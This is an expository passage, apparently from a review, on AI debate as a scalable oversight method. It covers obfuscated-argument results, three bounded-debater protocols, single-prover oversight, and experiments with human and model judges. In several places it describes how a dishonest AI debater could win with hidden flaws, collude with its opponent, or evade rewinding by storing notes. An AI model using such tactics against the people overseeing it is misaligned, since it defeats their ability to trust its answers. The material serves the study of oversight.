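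The judge can use this difference only if they know how easily the opponent could have found a mistake. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater might be able to explain this in the RSA case, so they do not expect that example to defeat debate. They found it much harder to tell the arguments apart in physics.

One of the researchers' dishonest argument trees defends the answer "It speeds up" with two sub-questions, both answered yes, each of which rests on further sub-questions. Early in trees like this, neither sub-question looks more suspicious than the other, and the researchers knew no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim. In another tree, about a ball attached to a pole, a commenter noticed that the honest debater had spread its doubts evenly over the claims, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

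Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Two honest argument trees already had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Even 99% confidence in each claim may not be enough for the argument as a whole. If 30 necessary claims each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there would be only about a 74% chance that all of them were right.

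Changing which side wins by default cannot solve this. If an argument stands until the opponent finds a flaw, a debater can win with an obfuscated argument. But if the opponent can defeat an argument just by saying there must be a flaw somewhere, a debater with a long but correct argument loses.

One commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of those. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only answers in the complexity class MA, where a proof is short enough for a judge to check with a small chance of error. This is much less than the PSPACE or NEXP they had hoped for.

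Another commenter suggested debating whether the argument looks obfuscated. An expert may well suspect obfuscation, but often because similar approaches have turned out messy before, which is hard to prove to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that a strange approach to a mechanics problem might look fishy, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

### What a search by a few people can establish

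Even one dishonest strategy that reliably wins shows that a set of debate rules does not work. The early free-text debates failed this way because evasive debaters misled careful judges. If people can find such a strategy, a more capable AI system probably can too.

Even if people fail to find a dishonest strategy that wins, a better debater might find one. Barnes did not expect experiments like these to give strong assurance, and hoped to support them with arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies. One such argument explains why a debater cannot keep changing the meaning of a word under cross-examination, but it does not cover a debater's argument whose flaw nobody can find.

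The evidence that debaters can produce obfuscated arguments whenever they want is also fairly weak. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written several such arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at writing them with practice. They had not systematically checked whether other physics experts could find the flaws.

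The group was small as well. The acknowledgements in the two write-ups list eleven people who took part in the debates or experiments, apart from the main researchers and the judges hired online. Barnes thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The team found a plausible way for dishonest debaters to win and several examples in physics, but did not measure how often they win. Theorists have since designed protocols to deal with obfuscated arguments, and the problem did not appear in some later experiments.

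## Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

In a debate of limited length where both sides see every move, one debater has a winning strategy, but a real debater may be unable to carry it out. For example, the honest debater would have to know the smaller prime to win the dispute about the factors of RSA-2048. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Theorists have since designed three protocols with proofs about bounded debaters, whose computing power is limited.

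### A winning strategy that nobody can use

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument that has ten subclaims in each round, exactly one of them false. Bob's winning strategy is to challenge the false subclaim every time, but he can only guess which it is. His chance of guessing right in all six rounds of a six-round debate is one in a million.

Alice cannot be sure of winning either, because Bob may guess correctly every time. So neither debater has a winning strategy that it can use, even though the game is determined. But if a developer trained the debaters on this game, Alice would still be rewarded for lying in all but about one debate in a million.

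*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes when this happens. In its model, debaters can get answers from human judgement, which they can predict, and from heuristics they learned in training. The heuristics answer some questions that people cannot answer directly and return "I don't know" for others. A debater can always expand a heuristic's answer into steps that a person could check, but there may be very many steps.

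Say an argument has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, for a million in total. If Alice writes the short version and expands only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps. But she can also choose steps for which the heuristics return "I don't know," so Bob can't tell which one to dispute. To be sure of catching her, he has to check all of them, which eliminates the saving.

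### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to write out the full version after all. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. The paper's protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

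The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. It works like cross-examination for circuits, except that the steps Alice writes out include her predictions of human judgements. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of any length T, the honest debater does work proportional to at most T log T, and a person makes at most one judgement. These limits hold however much computing power the dishonest debater has. Alice cannot win with an obfuscated argument, because Bob can find a wrong step by going through all T steps.

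People do not always agree, however. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, and change the rules:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the argument continues with a yes, and otherwise with a no. Neither debater can bias this draw alone.
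3. Bob may stop the debate at any step. The judge then puts that step to a sample of people. Bob wins if the share who answer yes is too far from Alice's probability, and Alice wins if it is close.
4. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the end of the argument stands.

In one of their examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to find the relevant studies and leave out any with clear methodological flaws. She drops one study and states a 3/4 probability that a person would find it clearly flawed. If Bob stops the debate there, human raters assess only that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find it clearly flawed. In a further version, Alice also proposes the research plan and justifies it step by step.

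With random judgements, the honest debater wins at least 3/5 of the time, whatever its opponent does. If the developers hold 101 independent debates and take the majority result, the honest debater wins about 98% of the time.

Alice could try to cheat by shifting each probability too little for a sample of people to reveal. Over a long argument, these small errors might add up to a wrong conclusion. The proof rules this out by assuming that the argument is K-Lipschitz, which means that if every probability of a yes changes by at most δ, the probability that the whole argument ends in a yes changes by less than K times δ.

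Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics from a survey of 1,000 people. If the argument depends on the average answer, shifting each person's probability of saying yes by 0.001 shifts the result by only 0.001, so K is about 1. If the argument depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, K is more than 430, because giving each of 1,000 certain answers a 0.001 chance of changing makes the result wrong about 43% of the time. They consider asking whether the number is odd almost meaningless, because a mistake about one person reverses the result.

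The number of people the judge has to ask grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. The constants are also large. With K = 1, the published rules require the judge to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, which takes around 20 million samples. The point of the theorem is that this number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is too large for anyone to use the rules as they stand.

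The version without randomness does not need this condition. Even if the meaning of a contract depends on a single comma, Bob can still win by pointing to that comma.

**The default winner.** An argument stands if no one challenges it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose the same rule for after training, when no person is judging, so the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. As in the single-pixel debate, Bob's silence is good evidence that no step is wrong, because he could have found a wrong step and won by naming it. This assumes that he wants to win and can predict what people would say about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

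The main drawback is that these proofs can be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI system may solve a problem quickly with heuristics learned from an enormous amount of training data. A version of the solution that people could check might then be as long as the training data. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a programmer who would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

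### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to short debates that follow one line of argument, but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. If his estimates are wrong, Alice has to show where.

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob states the probability that it is true.
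2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make it depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The rules compare Bob's first probability with the one that his new probabilities imply. If Alice named the right direction, she gains an amount proportional to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses that amount. If she said "about right," she gains and loses nothing.
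5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the rules compare Bob's probability with this verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes at least quadruple each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a report is accurate, and a dishonest Bob gives this only a 10% chance. Alice says that 10% is too low and names three independent checks, of which the report has to pass at least two. If Bob now gives each check a 50% chance, the claim has a 50% chance too, and Alice gains 0.4 times the stake. Bob can stay consistent by giving each check only a 20% chance. Alice then picks one of the checks and again says that his estimate is too low. If the judge finds that the report passes the check, Bob's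 estimate was off by 0.8, and the stakes are now higher. However Bob spreads the lie over the rounds, it counts against him when he starts telling the truth or when the judge evaluates a check.

**An argument with one hidden flaw.** Now suppose that Alice is the dishonest one. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob does not have to guess. He gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. (He can still hold that the ten are not all true, for example by saying that if the first nine are true, the tenth is false.)

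Nine times out of ten, the subclaim Alice picks is true, and Bob's estimate was too low by 1/10. One time in ten it is false, and his estimate was too high by 9/10. If she always says "too low," her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is also 0 if she always says "too high."

Alice can split the chosen subclaim into ten again and hide the flaw, if there is one, in the same way. Each new subclaim has a 1/100 chance of being false, so Bob gives it a 99% chance of being true. He is now usually off by only 1/100, and Alice's average gain is still 0. In the old protocol, each round made the flaw harder for Bob to find. Here he doesn't need to find it. If Alice can't find it either, she can't profit from it, and Bob wins by default.

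The theorem guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn at least a certain reward against any Bob, if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. Soundness means that for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who keeps her average reward low. Soundness holds even if the argument is unstable and nobody can find its flaw.

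For a question of length n, an honest Alice earns at least about 1/n. An Alice who answers only half the questions correctly earns at most about half that. Training can detect this small gap in roughly n debates. If Bob had to find the flaw by guessing, training would need about as many debates as the full argument has steps. With n = 1,000 and a full argument of n² steps, guessing would raise the number of debates from about a thousand to about a million.

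An argument is **stable** if small errors about the subclaims cause even smaller errors about the main claim. The main theorem requires that if the probability of every subclaim is off by less than some fixed amount, the probability of the main claim is off by less than half that amount. For example, Bob might give each of three true subclaims a 90% chance, with independent outcomes. If any two of them are enough to establish the main claim, it has a 97.2% chance. The error shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.8, so the argument meets the requirement. If the main claim needs all three, its chance is 72.9%, and the error grows to 27.1 points.

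An honest Alice needs stability because without it Bob can hide a big lie in small pieces. Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims that all have to be true. Bob gives each of them a 90% chance, so the main claim gets only 35%. He is wrong by 65 points about the main claim, but by only 10 points about any subclaim Alice could pick next.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, liars still receive very little reward, but honest debaters with correct arguments may receive little too. So Bob's victory does not show that Alice's claim is false. Like the opponent's victory in Lorenzen's game, it may only show that she could not establish the claim under the rules.

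Safety and usefulness are not completely separate, because debaters need some way to make arguments stable. The method that has a proof is to collect several independent pieces of evidence for each point and take a majority vote. If three studies each have a 90% chance of being right and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three rely on the same data, and so are right or wrong together, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so a developer who relies on this method for safety needs to know that the evidence is independent.

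**How much the theorem shows about real debaters.** Soundness guarantees only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by repeatedly testing his estimates against Alice and correcting any errors she could exploit. Each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. The resulting Bob is fairly small and fast, but the proof gives no practical way to find him, so training would have to do that.

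His size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, the relevant factor is 2^20, or about a million. Even with generous settings, the theorem's formula gives about 800 subclaims before accounting for an unspecified constant, which makes the factor 2^1600, a number with 482 digits. His size is still polynomial in the length of the question, so the theorem answers the theoretical problem, but it is far too large for a real system.

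Beth Barnes, who had found the obfuscated arguments in the human experiments, praised the technical work in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem. She thought the hard part had always been to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting long honest ones. The stability requirement excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct, which includes most proofs as mathematicians write them.

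Other commenters asked about the proof's assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes two similar models, with Bob able to see Alice's context or her reasoning, and that it fails if Alice is much stronger. Another supposed that people always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this bias, and Bob would have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a big issue that the protocol does not solve.

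### Random checks and a ban on fragile arguments

The protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but Bob doesn't estimate anything. The debaters agree in advance on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ (rho) for how fragile an argument may be.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers each of those. Under the agreed rule, these answers have to add up to her main answer, or she loses.
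2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes about the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it.
4. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim in social science that counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 90 papers and Alice says that 60 of them, or 2/3, are correct and support the claim. If the claim is in fact unjustified, at most 45 are, so she must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. If Bob picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 15/60 = 1/4 chance of catching a lie, even if he has no idea which papers she has misrepresented.

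Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers are in favour. A mistake about one of them would reverse the majority, so a random pick may have only a 1/50 chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him instead point out that the argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses, even if all 50 papers support the claim. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, since nobody should trust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong.

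The measure of fragility is **fractional block sensitivity**, which comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight, over all the subclaims, that meets this condition. He gives each of the 60 papers a weight of 1/15, because it takes 15 mistakes to reverse the conclusion, and the total is 4. Each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, because a single mistake reverses the conclusion, and the total is 50.

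The weights can differ. Suppose a bridge is safe if its foundations are sound and at least two of its three cables hold, and Alice says that all four parts are fine. One mistake about the foundations is enough to reverse the conclusion, so the foundations get a weight of 1. It takes two mistakes about the cables to reverse it, so each cable gets a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5, and Bob picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight, which is 40% for the foundations and 20% for each cable. If the bridge is unsafe, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a part that Alice is wrong about.

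In the general case, if Alice's answer is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a set that reverses the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

After d rounds, the chance that Bob has followed a false subclaim all the way down is at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. A lying Alice could therefore win 63 debates out of 64, so a single win is very weak evidence that she is right. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a lie. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch a liar about 99% of the time, whereas checking the whole tree would take 729,000 judgements if every claim had 90 subclaims.

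This depends on the judge making no mistakes. If the judge were wrong about 1% of the final subclaims, an honest Alice would probably lose at least once in 300 debates. The developers would then have to tell her apart from a liar who loses perhaps two or three times as often, which would take many more debates.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two branches end in the same question. Then a checker who wants to be right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgements, or about 51 in the example. This count includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so the limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which asks a person only one question. The limit holds because a checker who asks fewer questions is unlikely to check some places in the tree, and there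 is always a set of mistakes in those places that reverses the answer. It applies even if Bob is honest and sees the whole tree.

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that does best against such replies.

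In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the leader, so if training changes how she lies, Bob's old estimates may become exploitable and he has to learn new ones. In the protocol with random checks, Bob calculates his probabilities from the current argument, which is why Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. The term is slightly too strong for a single debate, because Bob would do better if he happened to know where the flaw was than if he picked at random. Over enough repeated debates, the difference becomes negligible.

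Their guarantee also holds for each question separately. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might get away with lying about a few of them.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Fractional block sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's task | Write out every step | Split the claim and say where Bob's estimates are wrong | Split the claim and answer every subclaim |
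| Bob's task | Stop the debate at a wrong step | Estimate how likely each subclaim is | Reject fragile arguments, otherwise pick a subclaim at random |
| Default winner if nobody shows an error | Alice's argument stands | Bob | Alice, unless her argument is too fragile |
| Guarantee | The honest side always wins, or wins at least 3/5 of the time if human judgements vary | Alice earns most on average by answering correctly | An honest Alice always wins, and each debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d |
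| Correct answers that may lose | Those whose full argument is too long to write out, or too sensitive if judgements vary | Those without a stable argument | Those without an argument of sensitivity ρ or less |
| Main cost | Debaters' work grows with the full argument | Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split | About ρ^d debates |

### Human judgement as a black box

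All three proofs treat human judgement as a black box that the debaters and the judge can query but not look inside. Complexity theorists call such a box an oracle. A proof relativises if it still works when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall argued in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi quote this in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) as the position of UK AISI's alignment team.

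The argument explains why debate needs a second debater. A theorem from the early 1990s, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE, which is as much as two debaters achieve in the 2018 theorem. But the proof turns the question into arithmetic. With 1 standing for true and 0 for false, for example, "x and y" becomes x times y. The judge then tests the prover's claims at randomly chosen numbers, such as x = 17.

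The method fails when the question depends on human judgement, because it needs values at inputs such as x = 17. A formula can be evaluated there. But if x stands for one digit in the description of a study, a reviewer can assess the study only with x = 0 or x = 1, because "x = 17" does not describe any study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem is false for some oracles. The PSPACE theorem for debate still holds, because the debaters only take turns making claims and the judge asks an ordinary question at the end.

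Relativising is only a minimum requirement. The 2018 protocol meets it, but bounded debaters can still defeat that protocol with obfuscated arguments. The requirement also limits what any protocol can achieve, since the lower bound of ρ^d depends on it. Li and colleagues conclude that beating this bound would take some assumption about how human judgement works, though they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind that judgement.

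Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and that both assumptions may be false. The objection applies most directly to doubly-efficient debate, where a false argument stands if Bob has agreed not to challenge it. It also applies to prover-estimator debate, where Bob could help Alice by giving high probabilities to her false claims. It matters less for fractional block sensitivity debate. Once the rule for combining answers is fixed, Bob only solves a small optimisation problem and picks a subclaim at random. An ordinary computer program could do that, and it would not collude with Alice.

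Chen and colleagues propose dropping the second debater when a computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If at least 5% of the judgements would have to be false to change the result, a judge who checks 60 of them at random catches a lie about 95% of the time. The harder part of their protocols is ensuring that the remaining debater, the prover, asked the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers.

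Some condition like this is unavoidable with a single prover. If the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check every one, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no general method avoids this. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. The results for one prover and for two therefore require nearly the same thing, that a few wrong judgements cannot change the answer.

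Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the single-prover approach more efficient by using the judge's control over the computer that runs the model. The judge saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model cannot adapt its second answer to the first question because it has no memory of that question. Guan and colleagues tested this on computations that call a simple image classifier in place of a person. For the largest computation, which called the classifier 67 million times, the judge needed only about 76 calls. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge does not reset.

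People can instead sign their judgements digitally, which also works for fragile arguments. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that a single prover can then convince a fast judge of the result of any computation, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The prover cannot invent a judgement, because it cannot forge the signature. The judge no longer has to rely on an honest opponent, but has to trust whoever signs. This approach doesn't reduce human work, since somebody has to make and sign every judgement the computation uses.

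## Experiments on whether debate helps judges reach the right answer

The proofs treat human judgement as a black box. Experiments can show how real judges decide after reading a debate in ordinary language, including how often the debater with the wrong answer persuades them.

In most of these experiments, researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. They put the judge at a disadvantage, either by hiding a text that the debaters can read or by choosing a judge who is less capable than the debaters. In the studies described here, researchers did not train the debaters during the experiment.

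Researchers usually report the judge's accuracy, because they want to know whether debate helps. To find out whether lying is rewarded, it is better to look at the dishonest debater's win rate. When there are two answers and only one debater is lying, the liar wins every time the judge makes a mistake. If debate raises accuracy from 60% to 84%, it has helped a great deal, but the dishonest debater still won 16% of the debates. A model trained against this judge would be rewarded for about one lie in six.

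Some researchers compare debate with a judge who answers without help. Others compare it with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. That answer is wrong in half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI are often in the judge's position, because they must decide whether to accept one model's answer. However, a real assistant may be right much more than half the time, and Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case.

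### Digits and hidden stories, 2018 to 2024

The 2018 proposal included a first experiment that used no language. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing six bright pixels, which they could not fake, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

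When the judge saw six bright pixels picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a debate, it chose the honest debater's digit for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Part of this gain comes from the format, because the debate narrowed the judge's choice from ten digits to two.

The liar, however, had favorable conditions. A search program with full access to the judge chose each of the liar's pixels after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. The liar tried all nine false digits on every image and won the image if any of them worked, but it still failed on almost nine images in ten.

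In the first version of the experiment, the liar had to commit to one false digit before anyone revealed a pixel. In the second version, the liar didn't have to commit, and it won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. It could start by suggesting a 3 and end with an 8, depending on what the honest debater revealed. The honest debater won this version only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

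Most of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. This probably happened because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

In two early experiments with language, both from 2022, debates of one or two turns about reading-comprehension questions did not make human judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these results.

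Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates over questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. The stories were science fiction and averaged 27,700 characters. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge stated a probability after every round and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

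Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy in June, four months after it started collecting debates.

Many of the dishonest debaters' wins involved mistakes by the honest debater or the judge. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, which left the debaters no chance to reply. In consultancy, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect judges to do better in debate as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters would miss less. They expect judges to do worse in consultancy as consultants become more skilled, because dishonest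 consultants would hide more. When GPT-4 took the place of the human experts, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) again used hidden stories. Its debaters were language models that submitted the best of 16 drafts. Human judges did better than AI judges under every set of rules. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that these human judges were up to 88% accurate.

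When debaters have a text the judge can't see, they can easily help by quoting it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on such tasks did not consistently make judges more accurate than they were when answering alone. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

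### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science-fiction debates had no reason to favour either answer, and in 91% of the debates they started out giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. By contrast, most people begin with a view on a medical or political question.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters in the debates and the consultant in the consultancies, and could cite scientific sources in either role. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the judges answered before and after the three rounds of each.

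| Judges | Form of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The difference of ten percentage points between debate and consultancy is statistically significant (p < 0.01). It understates how much an opponent reduced the success of dishonest arguments, because consultancy accuracy combines sessions with honest and dishonest consultants. In the 230 consultancies where the consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge held that answer in 90 (39%) at the start and 144 (63%) at the end. In the debates, the share of judges with the wrong answer fell from 37% to 30%. Judges were therefore about half as likely to end with the wrong answer when a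 second copy of GPT-4o argued against the one defending it.

Debate also misled judges less often. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points). Their statistical model supports this only weakly. Measured in odds, the estimated advantage was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with debate helping both groups equally.

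They also tried AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. When they gave both the judge and the debaters the human participants' demographic traits and COVID-19 beliefs, the judge's accuracy rose to 78.5%. These results are little evidence about whether weak judges can oversee strong debaters, since GPT-4o was both judge and debater, and its training data may have covered the claims.

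### When a critic helps

A judge can also have all the relevant information and still be unable to evaluate it. For example, someone can read every line of a computer program without noticing that it fails on certain inputs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this problem with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

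Elasky and colleagues did not require any model to lie. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second model, the critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had a proposer but no critic. Elasky and colleagues consider this a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy, which may look bad only because researchers make the consultant defend answers it would not have chosen.

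They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1 because plain accuracy can be high even for a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. An F1 score is calculated separately for each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect." It combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. This judge's F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect," because it never rejects anything. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, or 0.41.

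The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (p < 0.001) | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82% | 31% |
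| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 (p < 0.01) | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 (p < 0.01) | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. Part of the first result depended on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's gain shrank to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

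In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A proposer arguing alone makes the judge more inclined to agree, whether or not the solution is right. The critic can give the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others. The critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken, tending just to summarise the two sides. Elasky and colleagues call this pattern a hypothesis. With only five pairings, and both conditions failing in the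 same two, the results can't show which condition matters more.

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but the debates of two of them did not help the judge, so this advantage was not enough. The judge needs a critic who sees more than the judge does.

Removing the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, probably because the opening already contained what the judge could use. Judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they had in effect adopted its opinion, and further argument rarely changed their verdicts. This differs from the debates in the proofs, where the later rounds narrow a large claim to one the judge can check. Elasky and colleagues measured only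 the verdicts, and note that rebuttals might still be valuable in training.

The proposer chose its own solution, so its wrong solutions seem to have been mostly honest mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can help a judge catch such mistakes. A proposer that knew where its program failed could have steered attention away from that part.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, models also defended their own answers, but debate did worse. The paper used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own.

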